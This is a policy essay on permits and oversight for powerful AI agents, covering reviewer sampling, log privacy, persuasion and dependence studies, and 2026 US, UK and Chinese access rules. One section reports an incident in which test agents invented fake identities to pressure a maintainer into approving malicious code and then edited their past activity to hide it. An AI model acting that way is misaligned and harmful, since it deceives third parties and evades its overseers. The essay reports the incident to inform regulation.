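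The user needs at least 17 reviewers. At one decision a minute each, they can review 1,020 actions an hour, so even a small burst of activity would leave agents waiting or make reviewers rush. If each reviewer rests for 15 minutes an hour, the user needs 23. Without breaks, each reviewer would also make 480 decisions in an eight-hour day, which makes automation bias more likely.

The cheapest alternative is to have one reviewer look at a random 6% of the agent's actions. This is reasonably good at catching repeated behavior. If an agent repeats the same harmful action 12 times, the reviewer has a slightly better than even chance of seeing it at least once, and after 38 repetitions the chance is about 90%. But she has only a 6% chance of seeing a harmful action that happens once, and she will usually see it after it has happened, unless the agent has to wait for her review.

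She can make better use of her hour by reviewing the riskiest actions first. Suppose the hospital's rules class 50 of the 1,000 actions as high-risk because they delete something, use a new password or reach a new machine. She can review all 50 and still have ten minutes for a random sample of the rest. If ten of the 1,000 actions are harmful and nine of those are among the 50, she sees about nine, compared with 0.6 on average if she spends the whole hour on a random sample.

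This depends on whether the rules flag the right actions. If they flag only three of the ten harmful ones, risk-based review is still five times as good as random sampling, but the reviewer has only about a 1% chance of seeing each of the other seven. The small random sample is still worth keeping because it can show the hospital what its rules have missed. The user should not be able to predict which actions the reviewer will sample.

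The hospital could also limit the number of agents. At a minute per review, one reviewer can check every consequential action of three agents that each take 20 such actions an hour. If she reviews only high-risk actions, which average one per agent each hour, she could cover 60 agents. But a minute seems short for deciding whether an exploit could disrupt a ward. At five minutes per review, she could cover 12 agents.

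A cap on consequential actions per reviewer is harder to evade than a cap on the number of agents, because a user could give one agent the work of five. The pesticide rules set no maximum number of workers per supervisor, and evidence from medicine is of little help in choosing one. *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* compared hospital teams that had five trainees per senior doctor with teams that had two or three. Trainees and senior doctors preferred the smaller teams, but patients' outcomes did not differ. The smaller teams treated only 184 patients, too few to reveal a modest difference in rare harms.

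Reviewing every action in advance makes sense when there are few actions and each could do lasting damage. A hospital with 50 busy agents could require permission for high-risk actions and review a sample of the others afterwards, as long as it can undo those others. If it can't undo them and can't afford enough people to review them in advance, it should run fewer agents.

### The privacy cost of keeping records

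All of this supervision depends on logs, which can be more sensitive than the work itself. A complete record of a hospital security test might contain patients' details, staff passwords and working instructions for exploiting unrepaired flaws, so an attacker who stole it could break into the hospital's systems without using an agent.

The volume of log entries adds to the problem. Fifty agents that together take 1,000 consequential actions an hour create 8,000 entries in an eight-hour day, even if the hospital logs nothing minor. If 1% of those accidentally include patient information, 80 entries a day will contain it. Every reviewer who opens one sees information she may have no medical reason to see.

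People outside the hospital may also get access. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with Zero Data Retention. A law firm or a newspaper with confidential sources may reasonably refuse any permit that requires retention. Others will accept the permit but keep their most sensitive work away from the agent, or move it to an unsupervised model.

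Users also lose some privacy. A log that shows how quickly an engineer stopped an agent can also show when she took lunch. If her manager uses the log to judge her productivity, she has a reason to hide mistakes, which defeats much of the purpose of supervision.

Much of this can be avoided. Pesticide supervisors keep only a short record of who qualified, when and how. For most agent work, a permanent log could likewise record only the time, the user, the target, the type of action and who approved it. The hospital could store the full contents separately, encrypted, for a few weeks, open them only after an alert or for a random check, and log who opens them. Using invented patients in the test copy keeps the most sensitive information out of the records.

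A short log makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic found misuse among scientists through the details of their requests, and a list of times and targets would have shown very little of it. If the hospital keeps the only full copy, the provider also has to trust the hospital to report its own employee. As a reasonable compromise, the provider could receive the short log routinely and the full contents only when specific warning signs appear, with a record of each disclosure. This would still miss some misuse, and it seems hard to justify for work that could help someone make a biological weapon.

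### The hospital engineer's first months

Nobody else at the hospital is qualified to use the model, so the hospital hires a tester from a security firm to supervise the engineer. The tester sits beside her for her first ten sessions on live systems and watches the same screen, and either of them can stop the agent.

All ten sessions go well, and the chief information officer wants to let her work alone. The tester objects that ten clean sessions prove less than they seem to, because someone who let a harmful action through in a quarter of her sessions would still have about a 6% chance of doing so in none of the ten. He also can't tell how much she relied on him.

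He therefore sends her back to the test copy for two weeks and plants 20 mistakes in her ordinary runs without telling her where. She catches 18 and misses two, both after more than four hours of watching the log, so the hospital limits her sessions to three hours.

She then works on the live records system with the tester on the phone. He reads the log within two hours of the start of each session, and she needs his approval before the agent uses a new password or reaches a new machine. To leave this stage, she has to complete 30 sessions without exceeding her permission, and her incident reports have to match the log. In the twelfth session, the agent locks a nurse's account. The engineer stops the agent, restores the account and reports the mistake before the tester sees it, and he counts the prompt report in her favour. The session also counts towards the 30 because it stayed within her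 permission.

After three months, she is allowed to look for flaws in the records system on her own. This approval doesn't cover equipment on the wards, because nobody has seen her test any. When the provider releases a new model, she will have to complete two more sessions with the tester and another set of planted mistakes. She still needs the duty manager's permission to exploit a flaw on any live machine, however experienced she becomes.

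In the fourth month, she asks to run an exploit against the live prescription server at two in the afternoon. The duty manager knows nothing about exploits, but he is aware the pharmacy is about to prepare the evening doses, so he tells her to wait until eleven that night.

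## Protecting people from the agents they deal with

Contact with an agent can itself be a hazard, because the agent may persuade people, deceive them or leave them dependent on it. For example, the hospital's duty manager made the engineer wait until eleven when he heard her request. He might have found it harder to refuse if the agent had written it.

A permit to talk to a persuasive agent would mainly protect its holder, unlike the engineer's permit, which protects patients from her mistakes. Adults could fairly ask why they need approval to take a risk that falls on themselves.

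### Agents against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI model without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

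| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

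AI's lead seems to come from the length and speed of its replies. The models wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, they only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (*r* = 0.05).

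In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers, and people with no reason to stay might have ended the conversation. One conversation therefore seems unlikely to change someone's politics permanently. But even a temporary effect can lead a manager to approve a payment they shouldn't.

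### Dependence on a chatbot

Dependence takes longer to develop. In a 2025 study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship, and others cold and formal.

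People found the warm versions more engaging at first, but that advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 over 20 sessions. They still felt sadder than users of the cold versions when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100, and were more interested in future AI companionship. Their emotional and social health did not improve. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person came to want the AI more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about personal matters, this rose to about one extra person for every 11. This pattern comes from questionnaires and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

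For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longest ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial levels of each. But participants chose how long to talk, so people having a bad month may have used it more, and the study had no group without a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained chatbot companionship with lower well-being over about a year among Character.AI users, but only 439 of the original 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

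*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day randomised trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. It also cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which used manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, when users tried to say goodbye. A regulator could ban those messages without requiring anything of users.

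Few users seem to be seriously affected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment.

### Whether adults need protecting from themselves

John Stuart Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce her. But he thought a bystander may hold back someone who is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Once she knows about the danger, she can decide for herself. This reasoning supports warning an adult about a persuasive agent, but not refusing her access afterwards.

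Supporters of a permit need a further argument to justify refusing someone, such as that contact with the agent damages her ability to choose, as an addictive drug does. The trial by Kirk and colleagues offers some support for this, but the effects were modest and most participants didn't show the pattern. Refusal is even harder to justify on grounds of persuasion, because advertisers, preachers and friends also change people's minds, and few people think that listening to them should require a permit.

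Supporters could also argue that the harm reaches other people. If an agent persuades a hospital manager to run an exploit at a bad time, patients suffer. This argument is much stronger, but it applies to people who make decisions on behalf of others, and their employers can already require training.

A general permit would also burden many people to help a few. If OpenAI's figure is right, for every weekly user who shows signs of heightened attachment, about 665 do not. Screening could reduce that burden. Fang and colleagues found that people with stronger attachment tendencies tended to end up lonelier, and that those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent. But a test that refused these people would turn away many of those who most want company, and some may have nobody else to talk to.

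Age limits avoid most of this difficulty because adults already make many decisions for children. But these trials recruited adults, so they can't show whether the limit should be 13, 16 or 18.

### Warnings and training

A short warning can considerably reduce how much an AI model changes people's political opinions, at least for a few minutes. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with a model instructed to change their minds. Some first read that such models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Their opinions moved about 48% less than those of people who saw no warning (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the model would argue made no significant further difference.

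The researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed. If the warning worked equally well in Hackenburg's experiments, it would cut the models' 12.9-point effect to about 6.7 points, roughly what the professional canvassers achieved.

Telling people only that AI wrote something seems to do much less. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that policy messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average and that labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed the labels. That experiment used written messages instead of conversations, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the comparison suggests that people become more careful when they learn that a speaker has a motive, but not when they learn only that it is a machine.

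The role-playing course in *Train Yourself as an LLM* also made people harder to persuade. Their odds of giving money or choosing a promoted hotel were 42% lower than those of people who had watched a video about AI's history, though the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = .045). Persuasion fell both for an appeal from a real charity, Save the Children, and for a request with no good cause behind it. A course that makes people refuse everyone would protect them from fraud but also reduce donations to real charities.

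*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recommends letting people experience AI's failures, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. It cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which this kind of training also protected people against arguments it had not covered. It is uncertain whether that protection holds against an agent that can answer objections.

Experience alone may not protect people from becoming dependent on AI. In Kirk's trials, a month of contact with a warm model increased people's interest in future AI companionship, but a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later.

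None of these experiments shows that protection lasts for months. A permit that requires one lesson at the start may therefore give its holder little protection by the time they meet a manipulative agent. Showing the warning before each risky conversation is more promising, though people may stop reading it.

### Limits on contact

Session limits would have to be very short to prevent persuasion or attachment. The models in Hackenburg's study changed people's minds in about 14 minutes, and Kirk's participants became attached while talking for ten minutes a day or less. A one-hour limit would have interrupted hardly any of these conversations. It might help the heaviest users, but nobody has shown that cutting their use makes them less lonely.

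Informed consent given on the first day is limited, because a user can't know how attached she will be to the agent after a month. A provider could ask for her consent again after two weeks and show her how much she has used the agent.

Organisations could rotate the staff who negotiate with agents or approve their requests. This might stop staff from becoming attached to an agent, but it could also make them easier to persuade, since each new person will have seen fewer of that agent's mistakes.

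Having a second person approve an agent's action helps only if that person judges independently. If both people read the same persuasive message from the agent, they may both approve the action for the same bad reason. The second person should therefore decide without reading the agent's argument, and preferably learn the action's likely effects from another source.

The limit with the best experimental support is to hold agents to human length and speed. Doing this to the models removed their lead over the coached debaters. But it would make an agent tedious to work with, so an organisation might apply it only when the agent asks for money, access or approval.

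### Whether persuasion has a dose

Radiation workers wear badges that record their exposure. International guidelines limit that exposure to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, and to 50 in any one year. These limits work because exposure from different sources adds up in a single unit, and regulators assume that a higher total means a higher risk of cancer.

The closest equivalent for persuasion is the number of factual claims someone hears. In Hackenburg's experiments, that number explained about 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of conversations. But those are group averages, which are much less informative about any one person, and a limit on claims would count a useful fact the same as a lie. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also reports conflicting findings on whether tailoring a message to the listener makes it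 more persuasive, so two conversations with the same number of claims may not be equally risky.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of dose by varying a model's warmth in measured steps. People's attachment peaked at moderate warmth and fell when the model became effusive. A regulator who ordered a developer to halve a very warm model's warmth could therefore make people more attached to it. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth at which attachment peaked.

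Diving certificates are a better comparison in one respect, because a diver mainly risks her own life. Dive shops commonly ask for a certificate before renting out equipment, and beginners learn to stay within a depth limit and dive with a partner. But lessons about agents go out of date much faster than lessons about diving. The pressure at 18 metres is the same on every dive, whereas an agent can try another argument when the first one fails, and the next model may argue better.

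### China's rules on human-like AI

China regulates companies that offer AI services that imitate people. Five government bodies issued rules on 10 April 2026 that took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, Article 2 covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuous emotional interaction to the public in China.

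Article 13 of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) requires providers to promptly identify and respond to risks to users. Article 19 requires an easy way to leave, which deals directly with manipulative goodbyes. Providers must also carry out safety assessments, take measures against addiction and give minors and elderly users extra protection (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour (People's Government of Hunan Province, *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors*, 2026).

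China's December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI included an alert after two hours of continuous use (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). The daily conversations in Kirk's trial were all much too short to trigger it.

The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable people, and want the rules to consider mental condition too. This would direct help to more of the people who need it, but providers would have to collect or infer very sensitive information about their users.

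The definition also leaves gaps. An agent that spends ten minutes persuading someone to donate probably doesn't provide continuous emotional interaction. It is harder to say whether the definition covers general assistants. A third of Kirk's participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and most of them had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people drift into relying on AI for emotional support through routine use, so rules should depend on how they use a system over time, whatever the product's category.

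### People who never asked for contact

Every measure so far is designed to protect people who have chosen to use the agent. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its cyber tests had contacted people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

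In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

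AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the companies' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI can't yet tell how far the agent thought the people were part of a test. So although the case shows that this behaviour is possible, it gives little idea of how common it would be in ordinary use.

A user permit would have made no difference, because any scheme would have approved the user, AISI, and the maintainer wasn't a user. Nobody could have asked for his consent, limited his sessions or trained him beforehand, because nobody knew the agent would choose him.

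Disclosure duties could cover people like the maintainer. A rule could require an agent to identify itself, name its operator and state its purpose whenever it contacts a stranger. The label experiment suggests that identifying the agent would do little to make its message less persuasive, while the warning experiment suggests that stating the purpose could help more. Identification would still have shown the maintainer that several apparent supporters were one agent.

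An agent that invents identities won't reliably disclose that it is an agent, so the duty to disclose has to fall on the operator, who can block the agent from opening accounts or sending messages without a label. But operators who intend fraud will ignore this duty, and people may trust an unlabelled message more because they expect messages from agents to be labelled.

The maintainer's caution was the last defence. Security specialists responded by warning against approvals that depend on one person's judgement (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). A large company can assign a second reviewer, but many open-source projects have only one maintainer.

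## Who issues permits and who can withdraw them

Someone has to decide whether an operator may keep using an agent that has pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code. The decision could fall to the provider, a professional body, a sector regulator or a government. Each sees different evidence and has its own reasons to be lenient or strict.

### Four possible issuers

| Issuer | What it knows best | Why it might approve too easily | Why it might refuse too easily | Whom it answers to |
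|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The model, and what each user has done with it | Permits bring in paying customers | Misuse is embarrassing, and the applicant may be a competitor | Its owners and customers, and the courts if it breaks a contract |
| Professional or private certifying body | The applicant's skill and conduct at work | It lives on fees | Existing members gain if there are few of them | Its members, and any organisation that accredits it |
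| Sector regulator | The damage an agent could do in a hospital or a bank | It works closely with the firms it regulates | People blame it for disasters more than for delays | A legislature, and courts or tribunals |
| National authority | Threats, including secret intelligence | It wants to help its own industry | It fears an attack, or dislikes the applicant | Voters and a legislature, and courts to a varying degree |

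Only the provider can cut off access within seconds, because it controls the model. It also usually sees misuse first. But OpenAI and Anthropic both sell security products, and some of the firms that apply for their cyber permits sell competing ones. There is no public evidence that either company has refused a firm because it was a competitor. A rejected rival would struggle to prove that this was the reason, since private companies generally don't have to explain their refusals.

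A certifying body can examine skill in depth and expel a member who behaves badly, but it can't switch off that member's agent. Expulsion matters only if the agent's provider checks the membership register, preferably at every login.

A sector regulator can better judge the harm. A health regulator knows what happens on a ward when the prescription server fails, which a software company has little reason to study. But a consultant who tests both hospitals and banks might need two permits for the same agent.

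A national authority can draw on secret intelligence and make unlicensed use a crime. But it has little power over a foreigner using a foreign model, which is the main argument for an international authority. In aviation, a United Nations agency sets minimum standards, while countries license their own pilots and recognise one another's licences on international flights. A similar arrangement for cyber agents would be difficult because governments would have to trust vetting done by other governments that hack them.

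A single body doesn't have to handle every part of the permit process. A certifying body could test skill, the provider could control access, and a tribunal could hear appeals. But an applicant has to be able to find out who refused her application, and in the United States in 2026 that was often unclear.

### The American access decisions of 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it. They can also work with officials to choose those partners.

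The order directs officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, get these models where appropriate. It does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a hospital that officials left off the list of partners could not use the order to challenge its exclusion.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which customers were American.

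Officials worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for cyber work. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Combs reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government to express concern.

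Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud supplier, and found no risk beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that almost nobody in his industry believed the action had a factual basis. Stamos may not have seen everything the government had, but the government had not published evidence that would let other experts check his conclusion.

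On 26 June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. In a letter quoted by The Korea Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited Anthropic's work with "significant progress" on the models' risks. Fable 5 was still unavailable to the public.

The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers because the administration had asked it to start small. OpenAI said the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at attacking, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The company accepted the limit as a short-term step towards a wider release, but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". Sam Altman called the process less than optimal but praised the government's handling of a difficult situation.

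It is still unclear who chose the 20 customers. The Los Angeles Times reported that the administration had approved them, whereas OpenAI said only that their participation "has been shared with the government". A company not among them would not have known whether to complain to OpenAI or to the White House.

In July, it was still unclear who controlled access to the newest models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said the government now decided which companies got them. A White House official replied that the government did not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, since the government could choose who gets a model early without approving its release. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the partner lists for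 Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval.

The administration finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it exempted open-weight models. If so, a company could face a review for a model available only to its approved customers, while a competitor could publish, without review, a somewhat weaker model for anyone to download.

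In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported strong demand for places in a "trusted partner" programme, and confusion about it outside the administration. The programme gives companies advanced models before the public gets them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework does not require the government or the companies to publish the results of a review, or even to disclose that one took place. Altman did disclose that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the review "productive".

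Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until the United States had reviewed them. It wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to a Politico report relayed by CNA. In October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed this request (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026).

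The framework had apparently still not been published in early December. By then the administration was focusing on a separate voluntary accord with six technology companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of the accord's announced milestones requires the companies to give refused customers reasons or a way to appeal.

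The government describes its reviews as voluntary, and the June order supports that description. But other developers had a strong reason to agree to reviews after the Commerce Department showed it could take two models off the market overnight.

### When an agent needs a financial regulator's permission

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires the firm that offers an agent to hold a permit, but the customer who uses the agent doesn't need one. On 24 November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services.

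The Paypers lists the activities that may need authorisation:

- payment services
- financial promotions
- authorised information services
- credit broking or intermediation
- financial advice.

Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line for authorisation where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan. This is a useful rule of thumb, but advice and promotions can also require authorisation.

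Advice is probably the hardest case. General information is outside the rules, but a recommendation tailored to one person may be covered by them. An agent that has read a customer's emails could go from giving information to making a recommendation in a single reply, without its maker intending it. The FCA accepts that personal context makes these questions complex. It warns that some products may need authorisation at launch and others may need it later as they change, so it plans to keep assessing them.

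A company can't avoid the rules by calling itself a technology provider. Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain the week of the FCA's statement. Muse can renew car insurance, chase refunds and shop online, but unlike the American version it can't see bank balances or give personalised financial guidance. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that Meta wants to connect Muse to British banks once it has spoken to regulators and obtained any licences it needs. The public can therefore already use Muse for errands that need no licence.

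Firms that break the rules face fines, public censure or prosecution, and the FCA can ban individuals from regulated work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. A bank remains responsible for an agent it buys from someone else. The FCA also wants firms to consider whether to accept payments that a customer's agent orders. Each bank may therefore have its own list of trusted agents, even if customers don't need permission to use one.

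FCA officials have publicly disagreed about whether the regulator has enough power. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that Sheldon Mills, an executive director, said in July that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up with AI. In October, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee that the priority was to use existing powers fully. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that he thought the boundary for AI and advice might eventually have to move, but left that decision to Parliament and society.

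The FCA's weakness is that it is slow to issue licences. City AM's *Relief for fintech startups as government plans new short-term FCA licences* found that the regulator closed 35 applications for electronic money licences in the nine months to June 2025 and granted only six. Some of the others may have been poor or withdrawn. The government plans provisional licences that would let firms start some regulated work while they complete the full process over 18 months.

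Under British financial law, applicants can challenge a refusal. Before refusing an application, the Financial Conduct Authority must send a warning notice with its reasons and allow at least 14 days for a reply. If it still refuses, the firm can take the case to an independent tribunal.

### How to suspend a permit

A provider can suspend one function, one user or a whole organisation. It should normally take the smallest step that stops the danger. If a hospital engineer's account starts scanning a bank's systems, the provider should suspend her permit immediately, because a thief may have stolen her login and waiting for her explanation would give the thief more time. If she has forgotten to renew a training certificate, the provider can give her a week to do it.

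Suspending access can also cause harm. An agent that loses access halfway through a repair may leave a server exposed, and a hospital under cyberattack may lose its best tool for stopping the attackers. When the provider blocks the account, it should therefore also phone the hospital and let another approved employee finish urgent work.

Once the immediate danger has passed, the engineer and her employer need to know what the provider suspended, which rule it thinks she broke and what evidence it has. They also need a deadline for their reply and a reviewer who did not make the original decision. The provider could withhold details that would help an attacker avoid detection, but it should tell her enough to answer the accusation. If it cites only "suspicious activity", she won't know to explain that the hospital had moved its test server to a new address.

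In Britain, a tribunal can suspend a doctor as a precaution for up to 18 months while the General Medical Council investigates him. The tribunal must review the suspension within six months, and only a court can extend it beyond its original term. Before a final decision, the doctor receives the allegations and can bring a lawyer and question witnesses at a hearing. He has 28 days to appeal the decision to a court.

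American lawyers have a right to know the charges before their disciplinary hearing begins. In 1968, the Supreme Court overturned a lawyer's disbarment from federal practice because a state board had added a charge after he had already testified about the conduct involved.

An AI provider can't hold a full hearing for every account that a filter flags, and medical cases can take years. A short written review is probably enough for a refused application or a brief suspension. A permanent ban deserves a fuller review, especially if other companies will hear about it.

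None of these procedures fits when a model is withdrawn from everyone. Fable 5's customers lost access in June without doing anything wrong, so a hearing about their conduct would have been pointless. That case is closer to a product recall, where users need an explanation, enough time to switch if the danger allows it, and a way to get a refund.

### Shared blacklists and lost livelihoods

If one provider bans someone, that person can apply to another the next day. Providers could prevent this by sharing their ban lists, but one provider's mistaken bans could then spread to the others.

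Suppose the 100,000 applicants from the earlier illustration, 20 of them malicious, all apply to two providers. Both providers have the error rates used there, and their errors are independent.

| | Providers decide separately | Each honours the other's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious people who get at least one permit | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Honest people who get no permit | About 90 | About 5,900 |

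Sharing refusals keeps out between three and four more malicious people, but also about 5,800 more honest ones. In practice, the two providers would often make the same mistakes because they would rely on similar evidence, so sharing would exclude fewer additional people of both kinds. Sharing a list of proven misuse instead would avoid most of the unfairness, since few of the honest people refused would appear on it.

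Britain's construction industry shows the harm a secret list can do. In 2009, the data protection regulator found that a private body called the Consulting Association had kept files on more than 3,200 workers, some of whom had been union activists or had complained about safety. Large building firms consulted the files before hiring. Workers could not correct records they did not know existed, and some spent years unable to find work.

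American hospitals must check the National Practitioner Data Bank, a shared record of disciplinary actions and malpractice payments, before they let a doctor practise. The doctor gets a copy of each report and can dispute it, which makes errors easier to correct.

How much a ban harms someone depends on what they can do without the permit. A penetration tester can still work with ordinary tools or an open-weight model, so today a ban is less serious for her than losing a medical license is for a surgeon. It would become more serious if clients stopped hiring testers who work without the best agents. A permanent ban shared among AI providers could then end a career, even though a provider may think of it as closing an account. Shared bans should therefore require strong evidence and should expire unless the misuse was grave.

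### Capture, favouritism, free expression and nationality

Large companies can shape a permit scheme to suit themselves because they can spare people to sit on its committees. Critics saw signs of this in the White House framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration showed the framework in advance to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for it to be published.

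A defender of the framework could reasonably justify the meetings by saying that officials need technical advice and that the largest companies build the models most likely to need a review. If open-weight models are exempt, many of the excluded developers also had nothing to comply with. But this doesn't justify keeping the rules secret, because a small company whose next model may cross the threshold can't prepare for rules it hasn't read. The government could publish the rules and keep only the test questions classified.

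The suspicion of political favour is harder to settle. Anthropic had refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then cancelled Anthropic's contracts, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic was suing over this when the Commerce Department acted against its models, so retaliation is easy to suspect.

Some facts suggest that officials weren't acting on a grudge against Anthropic. OpenAI had a less hostile relationship with the administration but still had to limit its next release two weeks later, and Anthropic regained part of its access on the same day. However, officials asked OpenAI to start with a small release, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using. That could reflect a grudge or a real difference in risk. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell which, and officials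 who acted honestly can't prove that they did.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, objects that a few people are gaining control of a powerful "expressive technology" without democratic accountability. People use general models to write and find information, so a government that chooses who can use them also influences what people can say and learn.

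The best reply to the free-speech objection is that a narrow permit restricts an action, such as running an exploit against a hospital, and someone without a permit can still discuss the flaw. The line is less clear when the model only writes the exploit, because American courts have treated computer code as a form of expression. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled against export licences for encryption software, partly because the rules set no firm time limits and allowed no adequate review by a court. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the precedent is weak. The reply also fails for the June order, because users who had never asked about an exploit lost access to a general model as a result.

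Governments have serious reasons to consider an applicant's nationality. A foreign state may be able to force its citizens to hand over what they know, and prosecutors may be unable to reach someone who returns home. Countries often limit security clearances to their own citizens for similar reasons.

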